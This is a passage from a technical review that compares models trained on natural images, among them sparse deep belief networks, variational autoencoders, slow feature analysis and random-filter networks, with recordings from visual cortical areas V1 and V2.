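*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) drops the usual practice of repeating identical filters across the image. Its all-topographic networks learn smooth orientation maps in their first layer and, like cortex, give more space to some parts of the visual field than to others. Their errors also matched human spatial biases better than convolutional networks' errors did. This is a reason to care about topography, but agreement with human behaviour does not show that the orientation map has the right layout. *TDSNNs* (2025) reports prominent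 pinwheels in networks of spiking units, and smoother maps of spatial frequency and colour than in similar networks without topography.

Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, applied the same approach beyond V1 by arranging the features of a deep network on a self-organizing map. The layout separated animate from inanimate objects and large from small ones, and it had regions selective for faces and for scenes. The topographic variational autoencoder is a density-based counterpart that learns hidden variables for reconstructing its input and arranges them on a grid. *Beyond topography* (2025) cites a 2021 paper that used this model for category-selective regions of cortex. That work concerns areas far above V1, so it cannot supply the missing pinwheel densities for the PoT and topographic ICA.

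Work from 2026 extends the comparison to areas and animals for which good baselines are scarce. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* models MT, an area where many neurons prefer a particular direction of motion. Its expected pinwheel density is based on the assumption that the V1 value, π pinwheels per squared column spacing, also holds in MT. With a column spacing of 0.8 mm, measured in owl monkeys, this gives 4.9 pinwheels per square millimetre. Agreement with that figure would show only that the model is consistent with the V1 rule, because the figure is not a count of pinwheels in MT.

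*Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) simulates part of a fruit fly's visual system from a map of its neural connections. Neurons in the medulla, one of the fly's main visual regions, formed clusters with similar preferred orientations, and the smoothed map contained points that looked like pinwheels. The clustering is the more important result, since smoothing would produce such points even in a random layout. According to the paper, such spatial order had not been reported in invertebrates before. The evidence comes from a simulation and still needs checking against recordings from living flies.

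## Deeper layers tested with angles, textures and transformed images

The HPoT and its relatives have only two layers, and researchers have compared them with V1. The next area, V2, is harder to characterise. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* notes that V2 neurons respond to many artificial stimuli much as V1 neurons do. But some V2 neurons respond to corners and line junctions, and V2 neurons, unlike those in V1, prefer natural textures to noise with the same spectrum. If a stack of layers trained on photographs recreates the visual hierarchy, its deeper units should develop these preferences, and perhaps new invariances, without being designed to.

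### A sparse deep belief network

In 2007, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, compared a learned network with V2 quantitatively, which they believed nobody had seriously attempted before. They used a deep belief network, which is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM is a density model with visible units, here the pixels x, and binary hidden units h. Weights connect the visible units to the hidden ones, but no weights connect units of the same kind. Its energy function covers both:

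E(x, h) = Σᵢ xᵢ²/(2σ²) − (1/σ²) [Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ + Σᵢⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ].

Here cᵢ and bⱼ are biases, and σ sets the noise level of the pixels. Given an image, each hidden unit switches on independently with probability

P(hⱼ = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)/σ²)).

Given the hidden units, the image follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean is c plus the weight patterns of the active units. The density of images is therefore a mixture of Gaussians, one for each on-off pattern of the hidden units.

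A hidden unit in an RBM adds a pattern with a definite sign, whereas the hidden variables of the HPoT only set variances. With σ = 0.4 and a bias of −0.6, for example, a unit switches on with probability 0.02 when its filter output is 0, 0.98 when the output is 1.2, and almost never when the output is negative. The formula for this probability does not by itself make the unit phase invariant.

Ordinary RBMs tend to spread each image over many active units. Lee and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the negative log-likelihood:

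λ Σⱼ (p − average activation of unit j)².

A sparsity penalty pushed every unit towards the same low average activation p, set to 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second. Each training step applied contrastive divergence and then adjusted the biases to reduce the penalty.

They trained the layers one at a time:

1. Train an RBM with 400 hidden units on 100,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels.
2. Freeze its weights and compute the activation probabilities of the 400 units for each patch.
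3. Treat these probabilities as the data for another sparse RBM with 200 hidden units.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had shown that this procedure can optimise a lower bound on the likelihood if each layer has at least as many units as the one below. A layer of 200 units on top of one with 400 does not meet that condition, but Lee and colleagues point out that the method can work well without it.

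The first layer learned oriented edge filters. Most second-layer weights were close to zero, and the few large ones often joined edges that lay along a line or met at a corner.

### The angle test

Minami Ito and Hidehiko Komatsu had recorded from neurons in macaque V2 while showing the monkeys angles, each made of two lines that meet at a point. They arranged each neuron's responses on a grid, with the direction of one line along each axis. Twelve directions give 66 different angles, and each appears twice in the grid because either line can go on either axis. Moving along a row or column turns one line while the other stays fixed, and moving along one diagonal direction rotates the whole figure without changing the width of the angle.

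If a neuron responds to one line of an angle regardless of the other, its strong responses form a stripe along a row or column of the grid. A neuron that detected right angles at any orientation would produce a diagonal stripe. Ito and Komatsu found no neuron whose strong responses extended further along a diagonal than along a row or column. V2 neurons therefore depended on the particular lines in an angle and did not encode its width as such. In 29 neurons, only a small patch of the grid produced strong responses, so these neurons needed a specific combination of lines.

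Lee and colleagues gave their second-layer units the same test. In the sparse network, 17% of these units responded most strongly to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of V2 neurons. In a network without the sparsity penalty, only 2% did. A lack of edge detectors does not fully explain this low figure. Non-sparse RBMs usually learned diffuse filters, but some learned oriented edges with suitable settings and long training, and even then few second-layer units preferred corners.

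The agreement between 17% and 22% is a modest result. If peak angles were spread evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, a third of the units would fall in this range, so it is not overrepresented in either the network or V2. With 200 second-layer units, 17% is at most 34 units. Stronger evidence comes from four tolerance measures, which count how many stimuli along each line of the grid produce more than 80% of the peak response. Their distributions also resembled the V2 data fairly well.

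Two adjustments in the procedure favoured the model. For each unit, the team moved every stimulus across the patch, found the position with the strongest response and centred all the angles there. Because white lines on black differ greatly from photographs, they also scaled the contrast of the stimuli so that the top 0.5% of single-bar stimuli activated the first-layer units above 0.5.

Ito and Komatsu had left out neurons that did not respond well to the lines and angles, so Lee and colleagues looked for an equivalent rule. They made random blurry images by enlarging grids of 2 by 2 to 4 by 4 noise pixels, then excluded every second-layer unit that responded more strongly to one of these than to the angles. They set the contrast of the blurry images so that this removed about 5% of the units. Removing so few units cannot account for the gap between 17% and 2%, but the figures cover only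 units that respond to edges and corners.

In a second comparison, more units preferred acute angles than obtuse ones, and fewer still preferred three lines meeting at a point. Jay Hegdé and David Van Essen had found the same ordering in V2. Lee and colleagues thought the match more likely arose because contours, corners and junctions are basic to natural images than because the cortex is a sparse RBM.

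### The same match from clustering

*Modeling response properties of V2 neurons using a hierarchical K-means model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) supported that reading by getting similar results without a density model. K-means clustering represents data by K typical patterns, or centroids. The standard algorithm repeatedly assigns each patch to its nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the average of its patches. Hu and colleagues instead assigned each patch to its several nearest centroids, so that several units were active at once.

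Their first layer had 200 units. For each patch, the nearest three became active, and this pattern of ones and zeros was the input to a second layer of 200 units, ten of which became active. The first layer learned edge detectors and the second learned many corners and junctions. For the angle test, the team got graded responses by replacing the second layer's on-off output with a measure of how close each input was to the centroid. The distributions of peak angle and of the four tolerance measures resembled those of the sparse deep belief network and of V2.

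Hu and colleagues also retrained the deep belief network with different levels of sparsity. When the second layer's target activation was 0.02, its units looked like first-layer edge detectors. Corners appeared at 0.03 and 0.04. The target activation therefore mattered, although Lee and colleagues had reported that their results hardly depended on σ or λ. Hu and colleagues concluded that the V2-like units depend on a nonlinearity after the first layer and a second layer that is not too sparse.

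The two K-means layers took 69 and 43 seconds to train, while those of the deep belief network took roughly 2,500 and 2,700 seconds. The K-means model did less well on another test, which used small gratings to map the preferred orientation at each point of a unit's receptive field. Its maps were noisier and less smooth than those of real V2 neurons, which the team attributed partly to the first layer's abrupt on-off output.

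The K-means result makes the angle test weak evidence for density estimation specifically. Neither team tested random sparse combinations of edge filters, so it is also unclear how much of the match requires learning in the second layer.

### Does invariance grow with depth?

Corner detectors are more selective than edge detectors, but later visual areas also become more tolerant of changes in the image. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed a score for this tolerance. For each hidden unit i:

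1. Set a threshold so that the unit fires for 1% of random stimuli. This global firing rate is G(i) = 0.01.
2. Find stimuli that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible.
3. Transform them slightly, for instance by shifting or rotating them, and measure the share for which the unit still fires. This is the local firing rate L(i).
4. Divide: S(i) = L(i)/G(i).

A unit scores 100 if it fires for every transformed stimulus, and 1 if it fires no more often for transformed stimuli than for random ones. The division prevents a unit from scoring well by firing all the time.

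The team used gratings and natural videos. In the videos, the camera's view shifted, rotated in the plane of the image or moved around an object. The transformed stimuli were the five frames before and the five frames after the preferred one, which is a twelfth of a second each way at 60 frames a second. Scores for shifting videos were similar to those for gratings of varying phase, but scores for rotation in the videos matched those for rotated gratings less closely.

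Most of the experiments used stacked autoencoders. An autoencoder computes hidden values h = tanh(W₁x + b₁) from its input x and learns to reconstruct x from them. The researchers trained the first layer on 14 by 14 patches and each later layer on the outputs of the one before, up to three layers. They tried seven settings of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in every combination across the three layers, which took 343 networks. They then retrained the best network at each depth 100 times from new random weights.

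Average invariance rose with depth by a small but highly statistically significant amount. Deeper networks lost a little tolerance to shifts and gained more tolerance to both kinds of rotation. Changing the regularisation of a single layer had a larger effect, raising the score from 25.9 without regularisation to 32.4 for the best network. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that stacking layers alone may not be enough. These autoencoders lack squaring and pooling, which give the HPoT much of its phase invariance.

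A convolutional deep belief network improved much more. It applies each filter at every position in the image, then pools neighbouring outputs by approximately taking their maximum.

| Test | Score in layer 1 | Score in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grating phase | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Grating orientation | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Shifts in video | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Out-of-plane rotation in video | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The architecture has built-in tolerance to small shifts, so the rise on the phase test is unsurprising. The 80% rise for out-of-plane rotation is more interesting, since nothing in the architecture was designed to handle rotation. But the pooled units covered 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer and 31 by 31 in the second. A larger window keeps a moving pattern in view for longer, which may explain part of the gain.

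The team measured how much information single units in these networks carried about object categories. Every network did poorly, and none came close to the object selectivity of the highest visual areas.

### Learning from the outputs of complex cells

Another approach keeps the model of V1 fixed and learns only the next layer. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, applied ICA to the outputs of simulated complex cells with several preferred spatial frequencies. The learned units combined activity across frequencies at the same place and orientation. A sharp edge contains many frequencies, so this pooling suits edges better than gratings. The researchers predicted that V2 would show the same pooling.

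Haruo Hosoya and Aapo Hyvärinen extended the approach in 2015 with a model that Hyvärinen describes as estimating a new variant of ICA on simulated complex cells. Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz rebuilt the model in *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021). The first stage is the energy model of complex cells, at 36 positions, 12 orientations and 3 frequencies. Principal components analysis reduces these 1,296 outputs to 100, then overcomplete ICA learns 800 units and sets negative responses to zero. Phase invariance is entirely hand-built, and training determines only how the final units combine complex cells.

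Many of the ICA units responded to one orientation and were inhibited by other patterns at the ends of a line, along its sides, or at a crossing orientation. Others responded to orientations that converged on a point.

Bowren and colleagues replaced ICA with sparse coding in which all coefficients are non-negative and an adjustable penalty controls how many are active. The new units included corners, curves, circles and parallel lines. They then trained linear classifiers on the responses of each version.

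| Measure | ICA | Sparse coding, penalty 0.5 | Sparse coding, penalty 4.0 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure or background | 63.5% | 62.3% | 59.9% | 50% |
| Texture, 15 classes | 78.3% | 72.3% | 46.4% | 6.7% |
| Angle between two lines, 6 classes | 90.8% | 81.8% | 47.8% | 16.7% |
| Texture–noise pairs with any response | 73.9% | 15.2% | 0.6% | n/a |

The texture–noise pairs measured a property that separates V2 from V1. Each pair contains a texture and a noise image with the same amount of contrast at every frequency and orientation, but random phases. The texture modulation index is

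M = (r_texture − r_noise) / (r_texture + r_noise),

where each r is a response. Brain imaging in people gives an average of about 0.13 in V2 and much less in V1. The index of the sparse model rose with the penalty and came closest to V2, at 0.112, when the penalty was 2.5.

This match is fragile. At that penalty, only 2.4% of the pairs produced any response, and the average excludes the rest. When a unit responds to only one image of a pair, the index is +1 or −1 however weak the response. The average would be 0.112 if units responded only to the texture in 55.6% of the included pairs and only to the noise in the other 44.4%. Brain imaging, by contrast, averages over large numbers of neurons. The penalty that matched V2 best was also one of many that the team tried, and classification got worse as the penalty increased towards it.

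Sparse coding filled in gaps clearly better than ICA. When the researchers deleted complex-cell responses at one position and reconstructed the image, the mean squared error was 0.013 for sparse coding with a penalty of 2.0 and 0.786 for ICA. Sparse units represent whole structures, so they can restore the missing part of a line from the visible part.

Recordings from V2 give some support to an architecture that combines V1-like outputs sparsely. In *A Two-Layer Model Explains Higher-Order Feature Selectivity of V2 Neurons*, Oleskiw, Lieber and colleagues (2022) fitted models of this kind to individual V2 neurons, using data from two macaques viewing superimposed patches of grating. They report that the fitted models also predicted the neurons' responses to natural textures. The weights were fitted to neural data, so the result does not show that image statistics alone would produce them.

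### A variational autoencoder with a texture layer

In *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2025) trained both layers of TDVAE, a hierarchical variational autoencoder, on photographs, without fitting any parameter to neural data. Its generative model defines a density over images, and its recognition model estimates the hidden variables behind a given image.

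The generative model works from the top down:

p(x, z₁, z₂) = p(z₂) p(z₁ | z₂) p(x | z₁).

The upper variables z₂ follow a standard Gaussian distribution. A neural network converts them into sparse Laplace distributions for the lower variables z₁. The image is a linear combination of these lower variables plus noise. The team gave the model 250 upper and 1,800 lower variables for patches of 40 by 40 pixels.

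Computing the exact density would require integrating over all these variables. Training instead maximises a lower bound on its logarithm, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises estimates of the hidden variables that stray from what the generative model expects. The recognition model q factorises as

q(z₁, z₂ | x) = q(z₂ | x) q(z₁ | x, z₂).

It first estimates z₂ from the image, then combines z₂ with the image to estimate z₁. This lets the upper layer influence the lower one, as feedback from V2 influences V1. Csikor and colleagues treat the average estimate of each variable as a neuron's average response.

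After training on 320,000 patches, the model had 1,256 active lower units, with localised, oriented filters like those of simple cells. Only six upper units were active, and only five when the team repeated the training. *Top-down effects in an early visual cortex inspired hierarchical Variational Autoencoder* describes an earlier two-layer model in which V1- and V2-like layers also emerged.

The researchers tested both layers on synthetic images from 15 texture families with matched low-level statistics. They used a linear classifier to identify the family from each layer's average responses. Chance accuracy was 6.7%.

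| Model | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| TDVAE | 19.4% | 87.6% |
| Same kind of model, feed-forward recognition | 9.3% | 91.5% |
| Single-layer model | 10.7% | n/a |
| TDVAE before training | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| CORnet, trained to recognise objects | 13.0% | 97.7% |

Texture selectivity emerged from photographs alone and did not depend on feedback. It does not require density estimation either, since CORnet, a network trained on object labels, scored even higher. However, the classifier behind these scores used six upper units in TDVAE and 12,800 in CORnet. The untrained control also used only six upper units, chosen at random, so its low score may understate how much texture information the whole untrained layer carried.

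Training had compressed most of the texture information into those six units. Csikor and colleagues compare this with evidence that V2 populations also represent textures in few dimensions. The compression was not automatic in a model for larger patches, which kept only texture units after the team temporarily increased the weight of one term in the training objective.

Several response patterns matched published macaque recordings:

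- Upper units varied more between texture families than within them, with a variance ratio of 2.1 against 0.06 for lower units. V2 neurons also have higher ratios than V1 neurons.
- The upper layer was better for identifying the family, while the lower layer was better for telling apart images from the same family.
- Scrambling the phases of a texture reduced upper-layer responses but not lower-layer ones. The average modulation index was 0.027 in the upper layer and −0.062 in the lower layer.

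The last result has the right direction, but 0.027 is small.

Six units are too few to compare with 103 V2 neurons, so the team created 100 artificial neurons, each a random mixture of the six. Mixing them is mathematically reasonable because a standard Gaussian looks the same along any set of axes and the next network can undo a rotation. For the same reason, the density of images does not determine which axes count as the units. The comparison therefore supports a V2-like population, but it gives no reason to match any single upper unit with a kind of neuron.

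The features that a second layer learns evidently depend on the model. In the HPoT its units behave like complex cells, in the sparse deep belief network like corner detectors, and in TDVAE like texture detectors. A layer's position in a stack is therefore a poor guide to the visual area it should match. Csikor and colleagues suspect that small patches favoured textures over features that extend across larger areas.

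### Feedback from the upper layer

TDVAE also makes predictions about how V2 affects V1. In a Kanizsa figure, four notched discs create the impression of a square whose edges are partly invisible. Csikor and colleagues placed an invisible edge over the receptive field of each lower unit. The units responded on average 70% as strongly as they did to a real edge, but only 23% as strongly when the discs were rotated so that the square disappeared. Macaque V1 neurons respond similarly.

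Some of this response could come from discs that overlap the receptive field. In a stricter test, the team subtracted each unit's linear response to the figure and included only the nine units with little overlap and regular response peaks. All nine still responded more than expected. The extra response disappeared when the upper layer received no information about the image, and shrank from 0.076 to 0.014 when the team held the upper layer at zero. CORnet, which has no feedback, showed no such effect.

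In recordings, responses to illusory edges arrive late. The model reproduces the order of events because the researchers simulated an early stage in which the upper layer had not yet received the image, but it does not predict the delay. Comparing the same stages also showed a late increase in response when surrounding line segments continued a central one, which agrees with recordings.

The model was also tested on noise correlations, the tendency of two neurons to fluctuate together when the same image appears repeatedly. Given z₂, the recognition model treats the lower units as independent, so all their shared fluctuations come from the upper layer by design. Training determines how the correlations change from image to image. They differed more between natural images (0.503 on the team's dissimilarity measure) than between phase-scrambled versions (0.479), and much less between versions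 whose filter activations had been rearranged (0.333). In recordings from two macaques, both kinds of scrambling also reduced these differences.

The circuit is simpler than the brain's, where V1 and V2 have connections in both directions. The model's upper layer receives information through a shared feed-forward network, which the team likens to layer 4 of V1. The lower units never send signals upwards, so the two layers do not repeatedly adjust each other.

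### Models from 2026

*TAVAE* (Meszéna, Murray and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed TDVAE, uses a single-layer model and changes its prior to reflect a task that mice had learned. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) returns to training one layer at a time and evaluates its network on recordings from V1, V2 and V4. The V1 and V2 stimuli again pair textures with phase-scrambled noise. The network is trained to maximize manifold capacity, a measure of how easily groups of responses can be separated, rather than the probability of images.

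Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, found a hierarchy in a model that has no separate second layer. They extended sparse coding with a matrix M of interactions between pairs of units:

E(x, z) = ‖x − Φz‖²/(2σ²) + γ(σ) [Σᵢ λᵢ|zᵢ| + ½ Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ].

The columns of Φ are the basis functions, σ is the noise level, and γ adjusts the strength of the prior to the noise. A negative Mᵢⱼ lowers the energy when units i and j are active together, so activity in one makes activity in the other more likely. The researchers trained the model to remove noise from photographs, using a method related to score matching.

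Units with similar orientations along a shared line learned to excite one another, much like neurons linked by horizontal connections in V1. This let the model restore long contours from very noisy images almost as well as standard deep diffusion models. A large fraction of units lost their direct connection to the image during training and affected it only through other units. Yun and colleagues suggest that these units keep an image's features consistent with one another. Angle and texture tests could show whether these units also resemble V2 neurons.

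## Changing the algorithm, the architecture or the images

K-means clustering produced corner detectors much like those of a sparse deep belief network, so a model can resemble cortex without estimating a density. Researchers can look for the source of the resemblance by changing one thing at a time and keeping the rest fixed. For phase invariance, the main candidates are the training objective, the nonlinearity between layers, weight sharing across positions, and the images.

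### Slowness

Slow feature analysis replaces the density with a rule about time. The light reaching a single receptor flickers as the eye moves, but the objects in view change slowly. A unit with a slowly changing output is therefore likely to depend on the objects. From an input x(t), the method finds functions gⱼ whose outputs yⱼ = gⱼ(x) minimise the mean squared rate of change,

Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨(dyⱼ/dt)²⟩.

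Each output must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, which rules out a constant, and must be uncorrelated with the others. Each function takes only one or two frames as input, so it cannot produce a slow output by averaging over a long period.

Phase-invariant units do well under this rule. Suppose a pattern of stripes drifts across the patch at one cycle every ten frames. The output of a linear filter then repeats every ten frames, and the square of that output repeats every five. The output of the energy model of complex cells changes only when the pattern's contrast, orientation or frequency changes.

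Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, moved a 16 by 16 window over 36 photographs, shifting, rotating and zooming it at the same time. This gave them 250,000 frames. Each input was a pair of successive frames, which they reduced from 512 numbers to 100. They searched all polynomials of degree two,

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c,

where training determines the matrix H, the vector f and the constant c. The slowest functions are the solutions of an eigenvalue problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

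These polynomials allow squaring but do not require it. Shifting a grating by half a cycle reverses the sign of x, which reverses the linear term and leaves the quadratic term unchanged. A unit's F1 therefore comes entirely from fᵀx, and the unit behaves like a complex cell only if training makes that term small. In the HPoT, by contrast, F1 is zero whatever the weights.

Of the 100 slowest units, 98 preferred a Gabor-like stimulus and were phase invariant, and the highest F1/F0 was 0.16. One of the other two responded to the mean brightness of the patch, and the other to its square. Filters can also have negative weights in H, which the HPoT forbids, and many units had them. The response dropped by more than 20% in 10 units when a grating became too long, and in 7 when it became too wide. Complex cells in V1 show both effects. The units matched recorded cells well in orientation bandwidth,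 but their range of frequency bandwidths was too narrow, which Berkes and Wiskott attributed partly to the reduction to 100 dimensions.

They then varied how the window moved. Gabor-like stimuli appeared only when the window shifted, and shifting alone was enough to produce them. Rotation alone produced circular patterns and zooming alone produced small central spots, neither of which physiologists find in V1. With shifting alone, however, the units' preferred stimuli filled the whole patch. Adding zoom and especially rotation made them more localised.

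Another control replaced the photographs with noise that had the same average power at each spatial frequency as natural images. The results were almost identical. All but two units had an F1/F0 below 0.14, and the other two, at 1.47 and 1.53, confirm that the polynomials can also behave like simple cells.

Density models could not learn phase-invariant units from Gaussian noise. If two filters have uncorrelated outputs on Gaussian images, those outputs are independent, so their squares are also uncorrelated and a second layer has no dependence to capture. Whitened Gaussian noise also has the same distribution along every set of perpendicular axes, so independent subspace analysis would give every set of orthonormal filters the same likelihood. Slow feature analysis can still find phase-invariant units because the window moves across the image. Its complex cells are therefore evidence of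 adaptation to natural movement, but little evidence of adaptation to the edges and lines in natural images.

Berkes and Wiskott also mixed the 100 slowest units with a random rotation, which leaves their total slowness unchanged. The mixed units remained phase invariant, with a maximum F1/F0 of 0.37, but some had several peaks at different orientations and frequencies, unlike complex cells. The total slowness of the set accounts for the phase invariance, while the simpler tuning of the original units depends on extracting them in order, slowest first.

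The units' responses were also sparse, although the objective did not reward sparseness. Their kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails, averaged 12.9, compared with 0.4 for their inputs. Sparse responses in a complex cell are therefore weak evidence that sparseness shaped the cell.

### Maximising information

In *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons*, Tanaka and Nakamura (2013) objected that earlier models discard the sign of simple-cell outputs before the complex cells learn anything. For example, ISA squares the outputs, and Karklin and Lewicki's models depend only on the outputs' variances. Tanaka and Nakamura also applied this criticism to slow feature analysis, but that is too harsh because its polynomials contain linear terms.

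One network keeps the sign of each ICA output. ICA first extracts 400 outputs from patches of 20 by 20 pixels. The network passes each output u through a saturating nonlinearity, then splits the result into two half-rectified units: y⁺, which is active when u is positive, and y⁻, which is active when u is negative. Each of 400 second-layer units takes a weighted sum of all 800 responses, with positive or negative weights, and passes it through the same nonlinearity.

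Training maximises the joint entropy of the two layers, which measures how varied their responses are across images. In a network without noise, this also maximises the information that the responses carry about the image.

A short calculation shows why this objective favours ignoring the sign. If a second-layer unit gives y⁺ the weight a and y⁻ the weight b, then

a·y⁺ + b·y⁻ = ½(a − b)u + ½(a + b)|u|.

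The first layer already transmits u, so the first term is redundant. If positive and negative values of u are equally common, |u| is uncorrelated with u, and a second-layer unit adds new information by responding only to |u|, which requires a = b.

Training produced similar weights for units of opposite polarity, and almost all second-layer units had an F1/F0 below 1. When Tanaka and Nakamura shuffled the second-layer weights, most of the ratios rose above 1. Shuffling is a useful control here because this architecture allows ratios above or below 1. In an HPoT, F1/F0 would stay at zero even after shuffling.

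The units resemble recorded cells in some respects but not others. The ratios were much lower than in V1, where a substantial proportion of complex cells exceed 0.5. Enlarging the preferred grating suppressed 396 of the 400 units (99%), similar to the 94% of V1 cells suppressed in one report. But 44% of units responded more when a perpendicular grating surrounded the preferred one, compared with 63% of cells in the same report.

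This experiment is stronger evidence that phase invariance can arise without built-in squaring than that it can arise without density estimation. When a network has as many outputs as inputs, maximising entropy is mathematically the same as ICA, which is itself a density model. Tanaka and Nakamura's faster second model sets a = b from the start and amounts to ICA on |u|.

### Predicting the next frame

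Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, trained a model with four stacks on videos of animals. Each stack is a convolutional network with one hidden layer. The first stack predicts the next frame, 40 milliseconds ahead, from the previous five. Each later stack predicts the next activity of the hidden units in the stack below. A penalty keeps the weights small.

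The architecture includes convolution and half-rectification, but not squaring or a fixed pooling stage. A unit can still become phase invariant by summing half-rectified inputs with different phases, as in the circuit model of Lian and colleagues.

The first stack learned units with a centre and an opposing surround, like neurons in the retina. Oriented units in the second stack were mostly simple, and those in the third and fourth were increasingly complex. F1/F0 ratios formed two clusters, as in macaque V1, but orientation tuning was broader, with a median bandwidth of 37.5 degrees compared with 23.5 in the macaques.

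Singer and colleagues then changed the objective, the weights or the order of the video frames. The table gives the approximate number of units of each type as a percentage of the number in the standard model.

| Change | Simple-like units | Complex-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the present frame instead of predicting the next | 2% | 0% |
| Shuffle the trained weights | 1% | Below 1% |
| Shuffle the video frames before training | 4% | 13% |

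These results show that convolution and rectification are not enough to produce complex cells in this network. They are weaker evidence about density models, because a network can reproduce the present frame by copying it, without learning which images are probable or needing sparse responses.

Singer and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training three networks with the same architecture on different objectives: temporal prediction, slowness, and reproducing the present frame with sparse activity. They then used each network's responses to predict recordings from macaque V1. For 166 neurons responding to photographs, the slowness network did slightly better than the temporal prediction network, and the sparse network did slightly worse. For 23 recordings of responses to films, the temporal prediction network did best. So the ranking depends on whether the stimulus moves. None of the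 three networks was trained to estimate an image density.

The training videos also affected the deeper units. Some neurons beyond V1 respond to the overall direction of two superimposed moving gratings, not to the direction of either one. Only three units in the standard model did this, but adding sideways camera movement to the videos raised the number to 19.

### Random filters

Training may not be necessary if the architecture alone gives units their tuning. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, analysed a network whose units each apply one filter at every position in a patch, square the outputs and add them up. They proved that such a unit responds best to a grating, even if the filter is random.

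The proof is simplest when the filter wraps around the edges of the patch. Convolution multiplies the Fourier components of the image by those of the filter, so the pooled response is, up to a constant,

Σ |F(ω)|² |X(ω)|²,

where F(ω) and X(ω) are the components of the filter and the image at spatial frequency and orientation ω. Phase has dropped out of the formula. If the total contrast energy of the image is fixed, the response is highest when all of it goes to the component where |F| is largest, which makes the image a grating of any phase. The proof assumes that this largest component is not the filter's average brightness. Without wrap-around, a grating is still nearly optimal, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the width n of the patch grows.

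A unit can respond best to a grating without being sharply tuned. Suppose a random filter has an amplitude of 3 at its strongest component and 2 at another, perhaps at a very different orientation. Gratings at these two components produce responses of 9 and 4, so the second still produces 44% of the maximum response. A picture of the optimal stimulus would show only the first grating and make the unit look more selective than it is.

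The theorem weakens claims about learning in convolutional networks with square pooling, because their tolerance to phase follows from shifting one filter across the image. Researchers should therefore compare trained networks with random ones before crediting the training. The theorem does not apply directly to the convolutional deep belief network of Goodfellow and colleagues, which pools by approximately taking a maximum, but the same comparison would be useful.

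The theorem does not explain the HPoT's pools. The HPoT that Osindero and colleagues trained has separate weights for every filter, and nothing in its architecture makes one filter a shifted copy of another, so training has to find filters for each pool that match in orientation and frequency but differ in phase. The theorem is compatible with the density argument, since shifted copies of a Gabor filter are one kind of pool that a density model could learn.

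Saxe and colleagues also tested the role of convolution by using a different random filter at each position, which is closer to an untrained HPoT. They trained a classifier on the pooled outputs of 11 architectures, using greyscale versions of two standard image sets. Convolution improved accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points on NORB (photographs of toys) and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Without convolution, random networks still did significantly better than a classifier working directly on pixels.

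Pretraining each convolutional network with a version of topographic ICA and then adjusting it with object labels improved every architecture over random weights. On CIFAR-10, the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for the best random one. Because training included labels, this gain does not measure the contribution of topographic ICA alone. Many trained networks also did worse than random networks with better filter and pool sizes, so good object recognition is poor evidence that a model has learned the right features.

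### Altered visual experience

Changing the images allows a different test, because experimenters can make the same change to what a young animal sees. If the cortex learns as a model does, abnormal input should alter both in similar ways.

In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues made this comparison with five algorithms: ICA, sparse coding, a sparse autoencoder, restricted Boltzmann machines and K-means. Their visual test was based on kittens that wore goggles from the age of three weeks. The goggles removed most detail except at one orientation, and that orientation later became heavily overrepresented in the kittens' V1. The team imitated the goggles by filtering photographs to keep only one orientation. They mixed patches from these photographs with normal patches because the kittens also had some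 normal vision.

All five algorithms learned too many filters for the goggle orientation. They also gave similar results when Saxe and colleagues simulated rats raised with a repeating tone and monkeys with two fingers surgically joined, and no algorithm differed qualitatively from the others in any test. The researchers proposed that the results are similar because all five algorithms learn sparse representations that preserve information about the input. K-means in its usual form does not estimate a density, so the similar results are better evidence for sparseness in general than for density estimation.

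The fit was also partly due to selection, because the team trained about 60,000 models and reported the best settings for each algorithm. However, settings chosen for one sense worked nearly as well for the others. The comparison covers only linear receptive fields, so it cannot show whether altered experience would change complex cells in the way that models with a second layer predict.

Experiments with two eyes allow more kinds of manipulation. In strabismus the eyes point in different directions, so they rarely see the same thing at the same time. In monocular deprivation, one eye receives no patterned input. Osindero modelled both with a Boltzmann machine, a density model with binary inputs v and binary hidden units h:

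E(v, h) = −(vᵀJh + ½hᵀKh).

J contains the connections from the two eyes to the hidden units, and K contains lateral connections among the hidden units, which restricted Boltzmann machines lack. Contrastive divergence changes each input connection by an amount proportional to

⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ after n sampling steps.

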